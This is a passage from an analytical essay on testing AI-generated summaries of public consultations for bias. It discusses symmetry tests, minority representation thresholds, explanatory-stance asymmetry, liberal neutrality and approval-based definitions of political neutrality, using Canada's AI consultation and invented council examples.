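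The consultation questions may have caused some of the omissions. ISED asked how Canada could build public trust in AI. A reply that Canada should reject AI doesn't really answer that, so a summary organized by question has no obvious place for it. Outside the 12 sentences that Mahajan audited, the report does describe respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism, but it uses words like "many" instead of giving the number on each side. BetaKit counted keywords in the submissions to find out how common each theme was, and published the results as *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation. The results show a divided public*.

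Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarize. The audit can't establish this, because people helped write the summaries and Mahajan had no version written entirely by people for comparison. Officials may play down disagreement even without a model. Geist (2026), a law professor who read the experts' reports to the government, complained that the government's summary turned hard choices into balanced ones, but that doesn't show whether officials or a model made the change.

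### Brevity and tone

Mahajan also estimated how a person's way of writing affected their coverage, after adjusting for other measured features of the text. Being among the shortest fifth of texts lowered coverage by 0.039 on education and 0.037 on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Assertive words such as "must" and "essential" raised it by 0.023 and 0.025. Hedges such as "perhaps" also raised it, by 0.003 and 0.014. (Mahajan's discussion claims that direct language lowers coverage, which is the opposite of these estimates.)

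The measurements may explain some of this. A short text contains less for a summary sentence to match, so its score could be low even when the summary includes its only point. The list of assertive words includes "critical", so it would apparently count anyone who wrote about critical thinking as assertive, and the education summary mentions critical thinking. That can't be the whole explanation, because assertive texts did equally well on trust.

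People who counted as excluded on one topic often counted as excluded on the other. Of the 2,392 people who wrote on both, 154 had low coverage on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan infers that exclusion depends partly on how a person writes. It could equally depend on what they think, since a person who rejects AI in schools probably rejects it elsewhere too.

### How many people make a view worth including

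Measuring coverage only partly avoids the need for a neutral summary, because the tester still has to decide which comments express the same view and how many people must share a view before a summary should include it.

Voting theory has a minimum standard for representing minorities, called justified representation. Suppose n people want a summary of k points. If at least n/k of them agree on some point, the summary must represent at least one member of that group. With 100 residents and ten points, the threshold is ten people, so the ten opponents of the curfew qualify. A shorter summary raises the threshold. With seven points it is just over 14, so the summary can leave the opponents out.

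Whether a dissenting view deserves a sentence can also depend on how the tester groups opinions. For the Canadian education summary, the threshold is 2,496 ÷ 6 = 416 people. The 173 critics of educational technology and the 387 opponents of AI in society each fall below it. Together they number 560, which is enough if they would all accept one sentence as their own. The trust topic has the same problem. Its threshold is about 460, and the 193 people who distrust oversight and the 321 who reject AI exceed it only when combined, at 514. A tester who treats these as four separate views could find nothing wrong with leaving them out, while one who combines them within each topic would say that each combined group deserves a sentence.

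The standard is also quite weak. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* gives the example of choosing seven opinions, where two very popular ones might satisfy it and the other five could be anything. A stricter version requires each chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people. In a ten-point summary of the curfew comments, that would give the supporters nine points and the opponents one, though the nine could still repeat each other. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) study how to audit a similar choice, which organizers of a citizens' assembly make when they can put only a few of the participants' questions to experts.

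All these rules are based on how many people hold a view, and a council may have reasons not to rely on that number. For example, a single resident might point out that the curfew would apply to seventeen-year-olds on their way home from night shifts.

A tester can at least show the council how its summarizer treats small groups. Starting with 100 comments, the tester varies the number of opponents from 1 to 50 and records how often the summary mentions their view. Unlike in a symmetry test, the summary should change. The results show how a group's size affects its treatment, including the size at which its view disappears. If the summaries mention opponents' view 95% of the time when there are 20 opponents and 5% of the time when there are 10, officials can decide whether they accept that cut-off.

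### Which omissions rewording would reveal

A paraphrase test can't detect a summarizer that reports only the majority view, because rewording comments doesn't change how many people hold each view. For the same reason, it wouldn't have revealed the loss of rare reasons in DeliberationBank. It might help with people who felt they were in a minority, since the researchers think models overlook them partly because they write with less confidence. But sometimes "I'm not sure" is a person's actual opinion, and a confident rewording would change it.

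The effects of brevity and tone in Canada are better suited to this kind of test. ISED could expand the short texts without adding new points, or change "I'd like schools to keep paper books" to "Schools must keep paper books", and run its process again. Rewording one of the 2,496 texts would hardly affect a six-sentence summary, so ISED would have to reword a whole cluster of critics' texts, and a cluster of AI supporters' texts for comparison. If the critics' points then appeared in the summary, they had been left out because of their wording. If they were still missing, the cause would more likely be their content or the questions ISED had asked.

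The tester should compare the new summary with the original texts, because a longer or more assertive text could get a higher coverage score even if the summary hadn't changed.

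## Interpretation that favours one side or recasts every side

A summary can include everyone's views and still mislead a council about why people hold them. Suppose the council wants to build a clinic on an old burial ground, and two residents from invented neighbourhoods comment on the plan.

- Ruth, Northside: "Our dead lie in that field, and we owe it to God to leave them there, whatever it costs."
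- Tom, Southside: "A clinic there would save sick people an hour on the bus."

A summarizer could explain one person's view by their circumstances and the other's by a personal failing. A tester can check for this by swapping the two people's neighbourhoods and comparing the summaries.

| | Ruth from Northside, Tom from Southside | Neighbourhoods exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth opposes the clinic because | her faith makes change hard to accept | her people's graves lie on the site |
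| Tom supports the clinic because | patients face an hour on the bus | he has little patience with the buses |

Both summaries attribute the Southside person's position to a reason and the Northside person's to a weakness. The bias is in the explanatory stance, which is how a text distributes blame, context, legitimacy and benefit of the doubt among the sides. Most measures would miss it because each person gets the same number of words, both positions are reported correctly, and nothing is rude. A sentiment score might even pick out "graves" as the gloomiest word in the table. The swap produces the evidence, but the tester will see it only by asking whether each explanation refers to the person's situation or to their character.

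A summarizer could also restate every comment in the same terms, such as costs and benefits: "Residents weighed shorter journeys for patients against the emotional cost of moving the graves." This suits Tom, who was already talking about benefits. But Ruth didn't mention her emotions, and she said the decision shouldn't be based on costs. A council that relied on this summary might offer her a memorial garden as compensation and not expect her to refuse it.

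This summarizer can pass all four symmetry tests. It writes the same sentence when the tester exchanges the neighbourhoods, reorders the comments or rewords them. For mirroring, the tester has Ruth say that God wants a place of healing on the field, whatever it costs, and Tom say that sick people need the field for fresh air. The new summary is "Residents weighed the emotional benefit of building the clinic against the loss of fresh air for patients." The two sides have exchanged positions, as they should, but the summary again describes Ruth's duty as a feeling. A better measure wouldn't help, because a symmetry test detects only differences between summaries, and both summaries contain the same distortion.

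Non-economic vocabulary can also distort a comment. A summarizer that wrote "Tom believes the town has a sacred duty to shorten bus journeys" would distort Tom's comment instead.

### Three versions of the same question

*Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) looked for uneven explanatory stance in language models. The study is a single-author prototype, and it tested explanations of social situations, not summaries of people's statements. For example, Han asked why people might think that a woman in a workplace conflict lacks emotional control, and asked the same about a man. The answer about the woman was that stereotypes lead observers to see a normal reaction as too emotional. The answer about the man was that he openly shows strong emotions, for instance by raising his voice. Both answers are polite, but the first attributes the perception to the observers'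 stereotypes and the second to the man's own behaviour.

That difference might be justified, since stereotypes about emotional women could affect how colleagues judge them. Han therefore asks about each situation in three ways.

- The label version changes only the group, as in "A Black employee is repeatedly interrupted in meetings" and "A White employee is repeatedly interrupted in meetings".
- The role version removes the groups and describes two positions. One person starts with less authority and loses credibility when others interrupt, while colleagues accept the other as an ordinary speaker with authority.
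- The evidence version brings the groups back and states the facts. Each employee appears once with weak authority and once with ordinary authority.

If a model explains the Black employee's case differently because it assumes he has less authority, its answers about the two roles should differ in much the same way, and its answers about the two employees should match when the stated facts match. If the difference appears only when the group labels are present, the model is probably repeating a stock account of the group.

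Han wrote 32 families of questions, each about one situation in an area such as hiring, parental leave or security screening. Each family has nine questions (two on labels, two on roles, four on evidence and one on the general principle), which gives 288 answers per model. In 12 families for GPT-5.1 and 11 for GPT-5-mini, the answers looked clearly asymmetric on the label questions but less so once Han considered the role and evidence questions. Swapping only the labels would have overstated these differences.

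Han describes the other 20 and 21 families as stable. These include families whose answers hardly differed in any version, so the count doesn't mean that 20 biases survived.

Chance could also explain some of the weakening. A family could count only if its two label answers differed a lot, and each question seems to have received one answer per model. Differences selected for being unusually large tend to be smaller when measured again, even with the same questions. Asking the label questions twice would show how many of the 12 families weaken when the question doesn't change.

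The published numbers for GPT-5.1 are also slightly inconsistent. A family counted only if its label score was at least 2, so 12 such families would give an average of at least 0.75 over all 32, assuming no score is below zero, but the main judge's average was 0.656. Han may have classified the families with an older scoring method, which gave a higher average.

The role version is also hard to interpret, because its two questions describe different situations. In the family about emotional control and race, one question stated that people more readily see the behaviour of the person it described as threatening in a conflict. The answer repeated this, while the answer about the other role described a weaker and less lasting version of the problem. This difference isn't evidence of bias, because any model that reads the question should answer this way. Han, however, takes it as a case where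 removing the labels reveals a difference that the label version hid.

### What the judge has been told to look for

Han had language models score how far apart the two answers in each pair were in explanatory stance, and tried three scoring methods. These are the averages for GPT-5.1, where a higher number means a larger difference:

| Scoring method | Labels | Roles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
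| Older overall score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Judge with a list of features, such as who has agency and how the text frames the problem | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| Judge that compares the two answers directly | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

The score for label swaps ranges from 0.344 to 0.938, depending on the method. Removing the labels reduces the average difference by almost half under the older score but increases it under the other two. On a separate set of more contested topics, such as women-only spaces, one group of label comparisons received an average of 1.25 from the judge with the list and 0 from the judge that compared answers directly.

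What counts as a difference therefore depends partly on the judge's categories. They matter more here than the choice of distance measure does for word shares, because legitimacy can't be counted as words can. Someone has to tell the judge whether "her faith makes change hard to accept" is a neutral description, an excuse or a criticism.

Other studies of explanations use measures that would probably miss the clinic example. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared how five models justify decisions about different demographic groups in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. It measured length, sentiment, hedging, word complexity and how closely the explanation relates to the decision. One model's disparities in length were 5.9 times another's, so these measures do find differences. But the explanations of Ruth's and Tom's views are equally long, equally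 plain and free of hedges. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) is closer to Han's design because it compares explanations generated with a person's protected attributes disclosed, withheld or swapped. It measures sentiment and which facts about the person an explanation mentions, and neither would show whom the explanation blames.

Human readers can also disagree about whether two answers are asymmetric. A second reader reviewed 20 of Han's cases without knowing the first reader's conclusions. The two broadly agreed on 8 cases, and on 6 they disagreed about whether there was an asymmetry or how strong it was. For one pair of answers about women-only spaces, the first reader was highly confident that the answers were asymmetric and the second was highly confident that they were not. In the remaining 6 cases, the interesting pattern was something other than a difference between two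 answers. Twenty cases are too few to estimate how often readers agree, but they suggest that a better judge model wouldn't remove the problem.

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher argues that this principle can't define fairness without circularity, because nobody can measure similarity until they have decided which features are morally relevant. Testers face the same difficulty when they ask whether two explanations are equally respectful. It seems best to publish the judge's instructions, score the summaries with more than one set of categories, and treat a result that appears under only one set as a lead to check by reading.

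### When a vocabulary leaves something out

In one of Han's cases, a score for the difference between two answers can't reveal the outlook they share. Han told a model that women were underrepresented and faced a higher bar, then asked whether people should defend hiring policies that seek more women. The model answered yes. Han also asked whether men who lost out should call such a policy reverse discrimination, and the model answered no. The two questions come from opposite sides, but both answers describe the policy as a remedy for disadvantage, which may be reasonable given the evidence in the question.

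There is little evidence on how often models translate everyone's values into one vocabulary. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, some people complained that an AI answer applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question, which they found dehumanizing. People strongly disliked 8% of the answers, and 6% to 7% of the comments on those answers made this complaint, so it came up in about one rating in 200. The true rate could be higher, because people who already think in terms of costs and benefits have no reason to notice this kind of translation.

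A summary's vocabulary can also come from the model's instructions. Stray and colleagues told the model to end each balanced answer with a paragraph that "summarizes the trade-offs involved in the debate". That instruction presents every issue, including abortion and the death penalty, as something to weigh. People complained about cost-benefit analysis only slightly more often with these answers (7% against 6%), which isn't good evidence that the instruction bothered them. But a council that gives its summarizer a similar instruction has chosen the vocabulary of trade-offs, perhaps without meaning to.

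Fleisher's discussion of incommensurable values helps to explain what Ruth loses. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. A sign of this is that a small addition to one side doesn't settle a hard choice between them. If a councillor can't decide between Ruth's duty to the dead and Tom's hour on the bus, learning that the journey takes an hour and five minutes probably won't help. If the two considerations balanced exactly on a common scale, the extra five minutes would decide it. A summary that puts both on one scale therefore implies that they can be measured against each other, which Ruth would deny.

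A tester can check for this loss by reversing the symmetry test and making a change that should matter. The tester replaces Ruth's comment with "Moving the graves would upset our families" and runs the summarizer again. Upset families might accept a memorial garden, whereas a duty to God "whatever it costs" rules one out, so the summary should change by more than the noise floor. If "emotional cost" appears in both summaries, the summarizer has lost the distinction. The tester has to think of the distinction first, though, and someone who uses the same vocabulary as the summarizer may not think of it.

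### Neutral treatment and neutral effect

Whether the summarizer has been unfair to Ruth depends on what neutrality requires. Political philosophers have debated a similar question about the state. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) considers three answers to what it would mean for a government to be neutral between different ideas of how to live well.

- Neutral intentions: the government doesn't act in order to favour one way of life, or because it thinks one is better. Patten finds this too lenient. A government could make the majority's religion official merely to strengthen its own authority, and it would still count as neutral.
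- Neutral effects: policies don't make one way of life more successful than another. He finds this too strict, because even basic liberties make it harder for boring or unpopular ways of life to survive.
- Neutral treatment: the government gives each way of life equivalent help or hindrance, whatever the results. Patten defends this one.

He separates treatment from effect by imagining a town that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The treatment is neutral because everyone has the same right to the field, but the effect isn't, since the cricketers can't find enough players for a game.

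Symmetry tests mostly check for something like neutral treatment, where the summarizer applies the same rule whoever is speaking and whichever side they take. A summarizer that turns every comment into costs and benefits applies the same rule to Ruth and Tom, but the effect is unequal because the summary keeps Tom's argument and loses Ruth's.

The treatment may still not be neutral, though. Patten's test is whether a policy is equally accommodating, and a uniform rule can fail it. If the town opened its field to anyone who brought a softball bat, the rule would be the same for everybody, but only one group could play its own game. A cost-benefit summary seems closer to this rule than to the open field, since it puts both Tom's and Ruth's views in Tom's terms.

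Patten also recounts Thomas Nagel's 1973 objection to John Rawls. Rawls had proposed that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Nagel replied that this procedure already assumes an individualistic outlook, in which the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path without interference. A procedure can treat everyone alike and still have one side's outlook built in. Patten's theory avoids the objection because he doesn't claim that its foundation is neutral. He starts from a liberal value, a fair opportunity for people to pursue their own idea of a good life, and argues that this value gives the state a reason to be neutral. A council that needs cost estimates could likewise ask openly for a summary of costs and benefits, instead of presenting that summary as a neutral account of what residents think.

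Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, questions a later version of Patten's theory, asking how anyone would measure accommodation. Giving two schools the same amount of money may not be equal treatment if one is in a rich neighbourhood and can easily raise money itself. We need a theory of justice to say which kind of equality matters. Lister also points out that every policy has unequal effects compared with some alternative, so a judgment about neutrality needs a baseline.

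The comments themselves give a summary a more obvious baseline than a government policy has. A tester can check how much of each person's point the summary kept. But every summary loses something, and comparing Ruth's loss with Tom's requires a measure of loss that suits both, so Lister's first question remains.

Lister discusses official languages as a case where a state can't avoid favouring someone. Parliament and the courts must use a small number of languages. This disadvantages people who speak other languages, and the state may owe them some accommodation elsewhere. A summary also has to use some vocabulary, but it can use more than one. Patten describes three ways for a government to treat people neutrally, and each suggests a way to write the summary.

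| Patten's strategy for governments | A matching strategy for summaries | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Set general rules and otherwise stay out | Quote people without rewording them | Too long for thousands of comments |
| Provide only what nearly everyone values, such as a fire service | Report only plain facts, such as who supports the clinic | Leaves out people's reasons |
| Give each group comparable help of its own kind | Describe each view in its holders' own terms | Takes more space, and the summarizer must understand every view |

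Describing each view in its own terms seems the best of these options when the council wants reasons. Patten also gives a reason to take extra care with Ruth's comment. He thinks the case for neutrality is stronger for commitments that people experience as non-negotiable, such as religious obligations, because giving one up can feel like betraying someone. Tom would probably be annoyed if a summary misstated the length of the bus journey, but Ruth could reasonably feel that the council had dismissed her faith if it misstated her comment.

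### Asking each side whether the summary is fair

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) considers true political neutrality impossible for AI and recommends approximations. Stray (2025) proposes one, called maximum equal approval, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Under this definition, a model should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair representation of their view, with the same percentage agreeing on each side. Stray and colleagues later tested this idea in their survey. It comes partly from Wikipedia's policy that the main participants in a dispute should all be able to accept an article's account of their views.

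Stray wrote the definition for answers to questions, but a council could apply it to summaries by asking the people who commented. For example, a tester could show residents three summaries of the clinic consultation. Following Stray, the tester would ask whether each summary fairly represents the resident's view among others, rather than whether it's the summary they would have wanted.

| Vocabulary of the summary | Residents who cite duty and find it fair | Residents who cite welfare and find it fair |
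|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | 30% | 85% |
| Religious duties | 80% | 35% |
| Each view in its own terms | 70% | 70% |

All three summarizers could have a symmetry gap of zero. Maximum equal approval selects the third, because Ruth can recognize that "emotional cost" isn't what she meant even if the tester can't. It could also reveal the bias against Northside without a judge's list of features, as long as the tester reports approval by neighbourhood.

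However, a survey can find only the best of the summaries that the tester thought to include. Stray and colleagues compared eight answers to each question. If every candidate uses the language of costs and benefits, the highest-rated one will too, and residents on every side might approve of it at equally low rates. But low approval doesn't prove distortion, since people with strong opinions may see even a balanced text as biased. Stray suggests that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side. Before attributing low approval to the dispute itself, a tester should try at least one summary that stays close to people's own words.

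People may also answer a different question from the one the tester asked. Stray and colleagues had raters judge separately whether an answer included their view, was fair, summarized the issue well and deserved approval. The ratings were strongly related, and the researchers concluded that they all measured one thing, a form of approval shaped by ideology. So when residents say a summary represents them fairly, they may partly mean that they like it.

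#### Strategic answers

Residents have a reason to exaggerate if they know that their ratings will decide which summary the council reads. Suppose 70% of each side honestly finds summary A fair. Summary B leans towards the clinic, and 75% of supporters and 55% of opponents find it fair. A should win because both sides approve of it equally. But if about a third of the supporters who find A fair say they don't, its approval among supporters drops to 45%.

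| | Supporters | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A, honest ratings | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Summary A, after supporters exaggerate | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Summary B | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

B now has the smaller difference, so the supporters get the summary that favours them. Choosing the summary with the highest approval from its less satisfied side wouldn't help, since B would win by 55% to 45%. A tester can reduce the temptation by recruiting raters at random, showing each rater only one summary and not telling them what depends on it. The survey by Stray and colleagues worked much like this, and each rater gave one answer per issue, so we can learn little from it about how people would behave with something at stake.

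#### Who counts as a side

The result also depends on how the tester divides people. Suppose 50 residents oppose the clinic, ten citing a sacred duty and 40 worried about traffic. None of the ten accepts the cost-benefit summary, but 36 of the 40 do, so 72% of opponents approve. If 72% of supporters also approve, comparing the two sides shows equal approval and doesn't reveal the complaint that the summary distorts religious views.

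Treating the ten as a separate side would fix this, but other small groups could ask for the same. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, and calls choosing them perhaps the hardest part of the method. Someone could also exaggerate a position's popularity to win it a place. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing sides by how many people hold each view, using the same kind of threshold as justified representation. With 100 residents and five sides, a group would need 20 members to be guaranteed a place, so Ruth's group would not be guaranteed one.

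Equal approval gives a small group that becomes a side as much influence over the wording as a much larger one. Stray and colleagues see this as protecting minorities, though they note that designers could instead tie approval to each side's size. They also acknowledge the criticism that formal equality between a powerful side and a powerless one can preserve the imbalance. They reply that people often dispute which side has more power, so equality is a sensible place to start.

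#### Errors that everyone likes

People can approve of a false summary of their views if the error flatters them. Suppose the summary claims that supporters and opponents had both studied the council's plans closely, when nobody had mentioned reading them. Each side looks well informed, so neither has a reason to object. The council might then give the comments more weight than they deserve.

Stray expects that people who value accuracy will reject an answer with missing evidence or bad logic. This is plausible when an error helps one side at the other's expense, because the other side has a motive to spot it, but much less plausible when the error pleases both sides. To catch errors that please both sides, the tester has to check each claim in the summary against the comments, however many residents approve of the summary.
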